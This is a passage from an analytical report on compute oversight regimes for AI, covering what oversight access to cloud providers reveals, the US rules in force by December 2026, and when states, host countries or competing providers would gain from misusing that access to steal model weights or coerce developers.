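# Misuse of compute-provider access under compute oversight regimes

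## What compute oversight is and what access it gives

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The most advanced models use tens of thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, and many developers rent those chips because building one is so expensive. A compute provider is a company that owns or operates AI chips in large numbers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out their chips, while others, such as Meta, have kept most of theirs for their own models.

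A compute oversight regime is a set of rules under which providers, chip makers or inspectors record, report, verify or restrict the large-scale use of compute. Such regimes appeal to governments because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that anyone who controls a data centre can count and switch off, and because very few companies make advanced chips.

Suppose a developer in Germany rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider. The developer owns the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. The provider operates the machines that hold the weights. The United States is the provider's home state, and its law governs the company. Malaysia is the host state, with authority over the land, the power supply and entry to the building. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, supplies the chips' low-level software.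 If the regime has inspectors, they work for one of these states or for an international body.

Any of these parties could gain oversight access, meaning data, physical entry or control that they hold because of the regime. Misuse means using that access for a purpose the regime does not allow, such as theft, espionage, commercial advantage or coercion. Providers already know a lot about their customers, and a state with a court order or a competent hacking unit can learn more. Only the access that the regime adds counts against oversight, and in some cases it adds little.

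### Four roles for the provider

An early and detailed design for such a regime comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that providers stand between AI developers and regulators, roughly as banks do in the control of money laundering, and they gave providers four roles:

- A securer protects weights, algorithms and training data against theft.
- A record keeper collects and stores high-level information about who uses how much compute.
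- A verifier checks actively whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their workloads match what they declared.
- An enforcer restricts compute for customers who break the rules.

Under this design, the provider would in many cases keep the records and give them to the government only after a suspected violation or a legal demand, though regulators might require advance notice of a very large training run. This keeps most of the information away from the state but leaves it with a company that may sell AI models itself.

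Heim and colleagues warn that, under their own proposal, states would have "strong incentives" to misuse any access that oversight of providers gave them, because frontier model weights are commercially valuable and AI is strategically important. As examples from the two leading AI powers, they cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens and companies to assist intelligence work when directed, and the US government's use of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2022 to demand access to tens of thousands of Microsoft accounts. They expect providers to lose customers and the scheme to lose foreign support because of the resulting distrust.

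The two examples show that both states can compel companies to hand over data. Neither shows a state using access it got for one regulatory purpose to serve another, and neither involves compute oversight, which barely existed when Heim and colleagues wrote. The claim is therefore a reasonable prediction about incentives, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. The strength of the incentive would depend on what the access includes, which varies greatly.

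The levels of access below are ordered by closeness to the customer's model, from knowing the customer's name to holding the model itself. This is not quite the order of harm, because a provider can ruin a customer by switching off machines whose contents it has never seen.

### Customer identity and billing

Compute providers need few legal requirements to know who their customers are, at least on paper. Heim and colleagues used conversations with providers and six providers' privacy policies to list the information that providers collect: names, bank details, tax identifiers, government identity documents, login times, device types, and the IP addresses that a customer's staff connect from (network addresses, which give a rough location). Providers already share some of these records with other companies for fraud prevention and credit checks, with marketing vendors, and with governments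 that present an enforceable request.

Providers often lack proof of this information, since a customer can fake much of it. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a provider to establish and record who the customer is, would add verification. For large customers, it would also require a search for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the account. Heim and colleagues point to "enhanced due diligence" in finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky client. The provider would have much better records on its customers, and more people would have a right to read them.

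A government can use such files to work out who is renting chips through a shell company, which is the purpose of the rule. An official with other purposes could use them to find out that a start-up is quietly buying compute on a large scale, who is paying for it, and where its engineers are located. Knowing their location would help anyone planning to hack them. Such misuse would harm customers and the employees named in the files. Foreign customers are the most exposed, because the US rules described below single them out.

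Data protection law offers limited protection against misuse of this access. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects natural persons and puts fewer constraints on data about companies. Heim and colleagues see this as simplifying oversight, since the subjects would be a small number of corporations. That is reasonable, but it also means the law gives the weakest protection to the files a competitor or spy would most want.

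### Usage data

To bill customers, a provider records which hardware each customer requested, how long they had it, in units from seconds to months, and how much data they moved in and out. It also monitors power consumption and the traffic between nodes, the individual computers in a cluster, to keep its clusters running properly. Some providers record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Customers can hardly falsify the billing figures, and they can distort the technical readings only by changing how their software runs, which would probably slow it down.

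From these records a provider can estimate how much computation a customer has bought. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form it is one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's software actually achieves. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that run for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

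100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate. It requires only the invoice and an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate replaces the assumption with readings from on-chip counters, memory traffic or power draw. Power draw gives a rough estimate because it does not rise in proportion to performance.

In either case, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip's peak speed is rounded to 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 38,000 chips would be enough for the same duration and utilisation.

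A competitor who learned that the run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations would know roughly what the developer is spending. The run takes 216 million chip-hours, which at an assumed price of two dollars an hour comes to about $430 million. The competitor could also estimate the model's size. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (one number in the weights) per token (a fragment of training text), so parameters multiplied by tokens would come to about 5 × 10²⁵. That could mean one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, or two trillion parameters and 25 trillion tokens. The rule suits simple dense models and works less well for newer designs, so it gives only a range of possible sizes. If the record includes dates, the competitor can guess when the model will reach the market and plan its own launch accordingly.

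The competitor would not learn how the developer trains its models, or even whether the compute went into a single model. Heim and colleagues point out that the total is only an upper limit for any one workload. The developer could have used the same chips over the same 90 days for one giant training run, several small ones, or answering users' questions.

A rival state could use the number to judge how far behind or ahead its own laboratories are. If the record names the site, the state would also know which building to target and for how many weeks the most valuable model weights in the country would be there.

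A provider can already do all of this arithmetic for its own customers. Oversight would require providers to do it and would also combine their results, because a developer could otherwise split a run among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues consider standardised and aggregated reporting crucial for this reason. Combining the results would also add more new knowledge than anything else at this level. No provider now sees its competitors' customers, but whoever held the pooled records would see the growth of every large laboratory. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments use aggregated and anonymised figures for general policy. That would help smaller customers, but so few companies rent at this scale that removing the names may not conceal much.

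The EU already collects some usage data from data centres for environmental reasons. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity had to report their energy performance for 2023, including installed power and incoming and outgoing data traffic. These figures are for whole buildings, but when a building has only one tenant, they are nearly the same as figures for that customer.

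### Workload classification

Workload classification means using the same readings, taken over time, to infer whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among the nodes and little contact with the internet. Six commercial providers they interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024 said that providers often already collect such readings to tune the service.

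The research that Heim and colleagues cite is encouraging but limited. Researchers used a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 workloads to train classifiers that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Other teams achieved similar accuracy on different kinds of high-performance computing, in some cases from power draw alone. But these researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. AI methods also change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, so the same job involves both training and running the model.

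Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the provider collects labelled examples for each of its large hardware configurations, then sets thresholds or trains a classifier. The provider also asks the customer to declare what the chips are for, compares the declaration with the readings, and investigates doubtful cases. The declaration and the permission to investigate are both new, and the permission gives the provider's staff a legitimate reason to ask about a customer's plans.

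Developers should probably worry more about classification than about accounting. Through classification, a provider can learn when a developer stops experimenting and commits to a training run, and later how fast the use of its products is growing. The laboratory results on architectures suggest that a good classifier might also identify the type of model. This information would most obviously benefit a provider that competes with its customers or has invested in a company that does. Heim and colleagues note that Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and that Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic.

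### Control of the machines

At the lower levels of access, the holder can only observe, but the operator of a data centre can also grant and revoke customers' access, update firmware, and run the software that divides the machines among customers. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, since providers do it routinely. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data to recognise the model.

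Compute providers can already cut off a customer's access, and the regime would change who may direct them to do so. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may not have compute at a given scale, and formal channels between regulators and providers. While an investigation runs, a provider could slow a customer's computing, reduce its allocation or turn off a single workload instead of immediately cutting off the account.

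A government that can order a provider to stop a training run can also threaten to do so, for instance during a trade dispute. It can make this threat without obtaining secret information or stealing files. Carrying it out would hurt the developer and then the businesses that depend on the developer's models, and a country that rents most of its compute from abroad would have to take the threat seriously.

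Control of the machines can also give access to the data on them. Somebody with privileged access to firmware and system software may be able to read what passes through memory, unless the hardware prevents it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal note, reviews the technical and contractual promises of Amazon, Microsoft and Google to limit when staff may look at customer data and to offer encryption that can shut the provider out. These are the companies' own descriptions of their systems, and much of the protection applies only if the customer turns it on.

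Outside attackers are also a threat. Heim and colleagues think that present defences will stop most opportunistic attackers if both the provider and the customer are careful, but that they are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed groups. A remote stop command built for a regulator would give such groups another target.

### Physical inspection

Inspections would let people who don't answer to the provider into buildings protected by locks, cameras and guards. Heim and colleagues favour spot checks on providers to encourage them to report honestly how many chips they have and where. They also mention a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which inspectors could compare with what they find. They argue that checks would be considerably more necessary if providers screened developers, especially where the two are partners and so share an interest in false reports.

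An on-site inspection shows an inspector how many chips a facility has, their types and roughly how they are networked. A dishonest inspector could also note where the cameras point and where the cables and power lines enter, and might attach a device or remove a drive if left unobserved for a few minutes. Customers unconnected to the inspection are also at risk, since their machines may be in the same hall. The host state can already send officials into buildings on its territory under many ordinary laws, but entry would be a new power for a foreign government or an international body.

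### Declarations that include weights and code

By design, providers typically cannot inspect or retain a customer's code and data, but some rules would be hard to check without that access. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a developer trained on a particular dataset or ran the safety test it reported. Heim and colleagues call such checks "detailed workload verification" and say they are mostly impossible today unless someone looks directly at confidential material. They consider it unacceptable to let the provider read everything.

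One proposed safeguard is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolates it from the machine's operator. This could let a customer prove one fact without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in production, and one published method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. Designs for international agreements face the same problem, but the stakes are higher because the verifier may be a rival state.

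Access to the weights matters far more than any lower level of access. A thief who copies them gets, for the price of storage, the model that those 3 × 10²⁶ operations produced, and can train away whatever safeguards the developer built in. Code and training data may be worth as much over time, since they would also help a rival build the next model. Theft harms the developer first, and then anyone the thief uses the model against.

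A rule can in effect require providers to examine a customer's work without mentioning weights or code. Lu argues that a US draft rule of January 2024 would have done this. It would have required providers to report training runs based partly on what the resulting model might be able to do, but it didn't settle how to determine that. A provider can't tell from an invoice whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so on Lu's reading it would have had to examine the model's inputs, metadata or training data. The draft left the criteria to the Secretary of Commerce, so the Commerce Department might have avoided the problem by setting a purely technical threshold. Still, such a vague duty gives a cautious provider a reason to look at more than it needs to.

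### What the law required by December 2026

That draft came out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order made AI developers report their own large training runs. It made owners of very large clusters, those above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking, report the clusters' existence and location. It also required providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would have been exactly at the cluster threshold, and their 90-day run would have been at three times the training threshold.

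The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, proposed the rule for providers on 29 January 2024. According to Lu, a report would have stated that the training run existed and listed the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The draft also required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however small. Heim and colleagues note criticism that this broader requirement would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and the competitiveness of US providers.

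President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The draft was also based on an earlier order from his first term, so the revocation did not by itself end all of it, but no general screening duty seems to have followed. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported that on 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to renew a call for the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour.

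Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. The bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse by customers with links to US adversaries, according to the news agency IANS (2026) in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*. The sponsors say existing law stops companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, and the bill would amend that law. Moolenaar also said the bill would require companies to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users", which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme. The risk of misuse depends less on whether the scheme is called voluntary than on how much of a customer's content or records a report could include.

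One rule on remote access did take effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the public comments on it. It partly reverses the Bureau's earlier position. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy.

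Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre that later starts to serve such customers also needs a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

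The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives it as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so about 750 such chips would reach the threshold. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of the amount at issue in the 2024 draft.

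This is in substance a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, though it covers ownership rather than conduct. Providers keep the files on most customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security learns about a customer when somebody applies for a licence. Conduct matters only under the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, because an operator who relies on it must be able to say what the chips are doing. The rule also gives the United States a say over data centres for which it is neither home nor host state, solely because of where the chip technology comes from. Security officials were directly involved in the rule, as the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

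US policy on selling the chips themselves had moved the other way earlier in the year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Separate bills deal with tracking the location of chips. In Europe, as Lu notes, the AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risk" and apply stricter requirements to them, not to monitor the customers of cloud companies.

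The table sets these US measures against the ladder.

| Rung | In force, December 2026 | Proposed, pending or lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and billing | Checks on customers' headquarters and ownership under the November 2026 rule | Identity checks on all foreign customers (2024 draft); the screening duty Microsoft wants; voluntary reports under the Cloud Security Act |
| Usage data | The November rule's capacity threshold, which operators have to track | Reports on foreign customers' large training runs (2024 draft) |
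| Workload classification | Only by implication, through the exemption for recommender systems | Classifiers and customer declarations, as in Heim and colleagues |
| Control of the machines | A licence before serving covered customers above the threshold | Authority to halt training runs or deployments |
| Physical inspection | General export-control checks on shipped goods | Spot checks on providers; a chip registry |
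| Weights and code | No duty to disclose them under the November rule, which also removed an unenforced export classification for weights | Proofs by confidential computing; international verification schemes |

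## When misusing that access pays, and for whom

Somebody who holds oversight access and thinks only of gain will misuse it if that beats both behaving honestly and getting the same thing some other way. As a formula, misuse pays when

pV − qL − C > R

where p is the chance that the misuse succeeds, V the value of what it brings in, q the chance that others find out, L the loss if they do, C the cost of doing it, and R the yield of the best other route after that route's own costs and risks. R is zero if the only alternative is to do nothing.

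R matters as much as V, even though model weights are so valuable. If a state can already hack a developer cheaply, abusing an inspection gains it only the advantage of that route over hacking, which may be nothing.

### Why a party might hold back

The formula treats misuse as a single decision, but a regime goes on for years, and a party that abuses it may lose it. Suppose that taking part is worth b to a party in each period, perhaps because it learns what its rivals are training. The party could also make a one-time gain G by misusing its access. Others would detect this with probability d and would then end the regime. The party cares about the next period δ times as much as about the present one, with δ between 0 and 1. Losing the regime costs it δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). It therefore refrains if

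G ≤ d × δb/(1 − δ)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the gain from misuse is G = 10, the benefit of keeping access is b = 2 per period, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. The future benefits lost if the party is caught are then worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18. If detection is certain, the party would lose 18 to gain 10, so the regime holds. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is only 9 and misuse is worthwhile. The break-even chance of detection is 10/18, or about 56%, and it is the same even if the party can repeat the misuse every period until caught.

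δ also has to cover doubts about whether the regime will last. Say that in each period there is a one-in-ten chance that it collapses for some unrelated reason, such as an election or a trade war. The effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lost future to about 8.5. Misuse then pays even if detection is certain. Parties that expect a regime to fail have a reason to loot it first, which makes the failure more likely.

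The condition probably overstates the deterrent in one respect, because it assumes that the other parties would end the regime. If they still profit from it, they may prefer to complain and carry on, and a party that foresees this has less to fear. But the condition also leaves out sanctions and prosecutions, which would add to the loss. It fails for very large gains, since no plausible b would deter a state that believed one stolen model would settle its rivalry with another state.

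### What the weights are worth

Fortune reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Someone who stole one of their models could capture little of that revenue, because customers pay for a working service with support and a contract, and few large companies would knowingly build their business on a stolen model.

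For a state or a rival laboratory, a better measure is the money it saves by not training the model itself. The 90-day run in the earlier example would cost about $430 million in compute, before salaries, failed experiments and data. The spending of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how much those extras matter. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND.

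This value doesn't last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds, a model that costs $430 million to train today would cost about $150 million in a year. The best open-weight models, which are free to download, trail the leading closed ones by some months, so a thief who waited could get a comparable model without stealing it.

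The thief's real gain is therefore a lead of a few months. That might be of little use to a company that wants to sell chatbot subscriptions, since it would need many chips to serve the stolen model to many users. But it could be very valuable to an intelligence service that wants to find flaws in an adversary's software before the adversary does.

Oversight access close to the machines would be most valuable to misuse when a developer keeps a model to itself. Outsiders can't rent such a model or copy its answers, and open-weight models may take longer than usual to match it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it held a stronger system it had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

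Besides a model's weights, a thief may want the methods and design knowledge behind it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights and distinguish from weights. Stolen weights can be used immediately, without further research, while a stolen training method helps with every later model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An inspector is more likely to pick up insights than weights, since a conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough.

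### Evidence of demand

The best public evidence that somebody wants these capabilities badly enough to break rules is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies accept that it is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale here and to how the companies got access.

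The agencies name six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of requests, starting by late 2024. They allegedly used ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide their customers' identities, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies consider distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and think it greatly shortened their development times.

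The agencies state the extraction as fact, but say only that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not imply that the government ordered or helped the campaigns.

Some of the details conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. DeepSeek published the first version of R1 in January 2025, before Anthropic had released any of the Claude models on the list. Later versions of R1 and V3 could explain some of these discrepancies, but not the mid-2025 end date. The errors don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

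China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By 10 September, the foreign ministry had not answered the specific allegations, and none of the companies was publicly known to have done so, wrote Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. A company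 may have legal reasons not to comment, so silence proves little either way.

Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations before. Anthropic repeated its own two days after the advisory, in a threat report that named Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Both companies can see the traffic on their systems, so they are in a good position to know. But they also compete with the firms they accuse, and Chinese models have been winning American customers.

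Nobody in this affair is alleged to have stolen weights or abused oversight access, and anyone with an account could have done most of what is alleged. If the allegations are broadly true, demand for frontier capabilities is strong, and several companies were willing to break contracts to meet it. But they also had a cheap way to meet it that required no privileged access to a data centre, which raises R and lowers the return on abusing a compute regime.

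The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers pool information to spot campaigns spread over several companies. This would help against distillation, but it would also create a shared record of who uses which American models and how much, and that record would be worth stealing.

### How hard it is to steal weights by other means

In 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the protection of model weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the developer should be able to withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse the classes, define them by people, time and money:

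- The weakest attacker is roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- The fourth class resembles a hundred specialists who work for a year with up to $10 million and the resources of a state. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred such operations a year.
- The fifth and strongest has about a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

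A developer at SL3 can keep out criminal syndicates but can't count on stopping the fourth class. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, who said even SL3 is "well below what you need" against a state like China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary and notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

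Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, but it matters less for the conclusion, because Anthropic had conceded much the same in its own risk report in August. As Faisal recounts, the company wrote that sophisticated insiders and states able to exploit previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards, and that no frontier developer did better.

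These ratings give a rough cost for the other route, theft. An operation of the fourth class costs at most $10 million, and the compute for the model in the example cost $430 million. Counting money alone, the operation is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 2.3%. This ignores retaliation, and the $10 million comes from a framework's definition rather than the cost of an actual theft. But the gap is so wide that the operation would still be worth trying at a much higher cost.

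Recent break-ins support this. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI in 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Getting into a company is much easier than copying a very large file out of it unnoticed, so the episode is better evidence that attackers can get in than that they can steal such a file. Governments are vulnerable too. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to enter several US agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to a New York Times report carried in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The officials' evidence is not public.

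### Does oversight access add anything?

If developers are this exposed, a state that can hack them seems to gain little from abusing oversight. This is the main objection to worrying about misuse, and it is a good one for a handful of states, because a second route to the same weights mostly duplicates the first. Suppose, again for illustration, that hacking succeeds 60% of the time and an abused inspection 50% of the time, independently of each other. A state that tries both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, so the inspection adds only 20 percentage points to its chance of success.

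The usual reply is that oversight access may take less effort than a hack, attract less notice and be easier to deny. It would take less effort if the regime has already let an inspector into the building or an official into the database, since getting in is the hardest step. That helps someone steal model weights only if the access reaches close to the weights, and most of the access in force or proposed in December 2026 does not. Lists of sites, training dates and staff locations would instead make a hack easier, so a state would use the regime to prepare a hack rather than to replace one.

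The claim that misusing access is quieter than breaking in is convincing for records, because an official who reads a usage file for the wrong reason takes the same steps as an honest official and sets off no intrusion alarm. The claim is less convincing for anything that requires copying terabytes of data or attaching a device.

Misuse of access is easy to pass off as a routine check, but the culprit is harder to hide than a remote hacker would be, because the regime keeps a list of the people who had access. A state that values anonymity above all may well prefer to hack.

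The objection also applies only to states with strong hacking services. A country without them has a low R, so oversight access might be its only realistic route to a frontier model. Many countries that could host data centres or send inspectors to an international body are in that position.

The objection also may not hold in five years. If developers reach SL5, the other route could cost a state up to $1 billion, more than the compute for the model in the example, and still fail. Abusing oversight would then be much more attractive by comparison, unless the regime's own security had improved at the same pace. A developer that spends heavily on protecting its weights but admits poorly vetted inspectors still leaves the weights exposed through those inspectors.

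### What detection would cost

Lost cloud sales are the most obvious penalty for misuse. Heim and colleagues warned that distrust alone may drive foreign customers away, and a proven case would presumably be worse. Nobody can yet quantify this loss for compute oversight, but it depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. A developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has few suppliers to choose from, so in the short run it may protest but stay. Over several years it can move, and its government can subsidise a domestic alternative.

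Retaliation is harder to judge. The distillation dispute suggests that an accusation alone does a state little harm. Three US agencies publicly accused China's leading AI companies of large-scale extraction, and the Associated Press still expected AI governance to figure in talks between Presidents Trump and Xi later that month. Beijing's threat of countermeasures also shows that a victim may hesitate to punish because the accused state could respond. Stealing weights through an agreed inspection would be more serious, because it would break a promise between governments and not just a company's terms of use, so one can't simply infer its consequences from this dispute.

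The regime's collapse would be the heaviest penalty for a party that relies on it, but hardly a penalty for a state that joined reluctantly.

These losses often fall on people other than the decision-maker. An intelligence service that copies a model gets the credit, while cloud companies lose the sales and diplomats lose the agreement. A service might therefore misuse its access even when doing so is plainly bad for its own country. The repeated-play condition treats a state as one player with one set of interests, and in that respect it is too optimistic.

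### Home, host and rival states

A home state gains little from stealing its own developers' weights because it can buy access to their models or use its legal powers, which the next section covers. It is more interested in the files on foreign customers.

The home state can also threaten to cut customers off. A threat succeeds only if the target knows who is making it, so detection is certain (d = 1). The prospect of losing customers afterwards restrains the home state, so its position is strongest when they have no other supplier. The gain may also be a lasting concession, which makes G larger than it would be for any single theft. The same reasoning applies to the United States with Amazon, Microsoft and Google and to China with Alibaba and Tencent, in proportion to how many foreign customers depend on each.

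A host state has the data center on its territory, so it could enter under the pretext of an inspection and copy what it finds, or seize the machines as leverage in a dispute. Unlike most thieves, it would also have chips at hand to run a stolen model, unless the provider or chip maker could disable them from abroad. A smaller host might profit more from selling its access to a third country than from using the model itself.

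Hosting, however, is a long-term business. A country that wants more data centres has a large b, and open seizure would end further investment and probably further chip supplies. In ordinary times, such a country should comfortably meet the condition for holding back. If a war or a severe sanctions dispute leads the host to expect the data centres to close anyway, its δ drops sharply, and it may seize data centres it had protected for years.

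A rival state's opportunities depend largely on who runs the regime. Under a national scheme, such as the US rules described earlier, a foreign rival has no access of its own and must steal it from those who do, so the regime gives it one more target. If officials are right about the recent breaches, hackers got into the kind of networks that might store pooled compute records.

Under an international scheme, a rival state would have the right to send inspectors. It would also have the most to gain of any state from misusing their access, since it wants both the weights and the timing of its competitor's next model. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would likewise have every reason to look beyond the chip count to see how close Chinese laboratories are. Rival states would also value the regime most, because it gives each an assurance about the other that is hard to get elsewhere.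 They therefore have the largest G and potentially the largest b, and it would be rash to predict in general which outweighs the other.

### Providers that compete with their customers

A provider that also builds models, or has a financial stake in a laboratory that does, can use oversight access without breaking into anything. If it owns part of a customer, it loses money when that customer's weights leak, so it has a reason to guard them well. But it stands to gain if the weights of the customer's competitors leak, and those competitors may rent machines from it too.

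Stealing model weights outright would make little sense for a large cloud company, because banks, hospitals and governments trust it with their data, and a discovered theft would put all of that business at risk. Minor misuse is more likely. A sales manager who has read a rival laboratory's usage data could adjust a price, and a product team could bring a launch forward by a few weeks. With the earlier values of b = 2 and δ = 0.9, but a gain of only 1, such misuse is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. The actual chance is unlikely to be higher than that, because these decisions leave almost no trace.

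Some people would not rule out the larger crime. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* assumes that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. It interprets Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of published safety commitments, as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, and argues that Anthropic probably could not keep that promise. The assumption is sound for weights that a host can read, but weaker if the weights are inside locked-down hardware that receives keys only when needed, in a building designed to guard against dishonest employees.

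The remaining disagreement is about whether executives at a lagging provider have a motive to misuse their access. People who believe the leading AI company will soon dominate the economy think the enormous gain would tempt them. People who expect several comparable models, each overtaken within months, see no reason for these executives to risk prison. The second view fits the recent record better, but it is less reassuring about models that developers withhold from the public, because the gap between those models may be wider and outsiders can't measure it.

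The misuse described so far relies on access that hosts already have. Oversight adds to the risk if it requires providers to classify workloads and ask customers about their plans, because that data would otherwise be scattered or never collected. The later section on institutions discusses how far rules can separate a provider's hosting business from its AI business.

### Individual insiders

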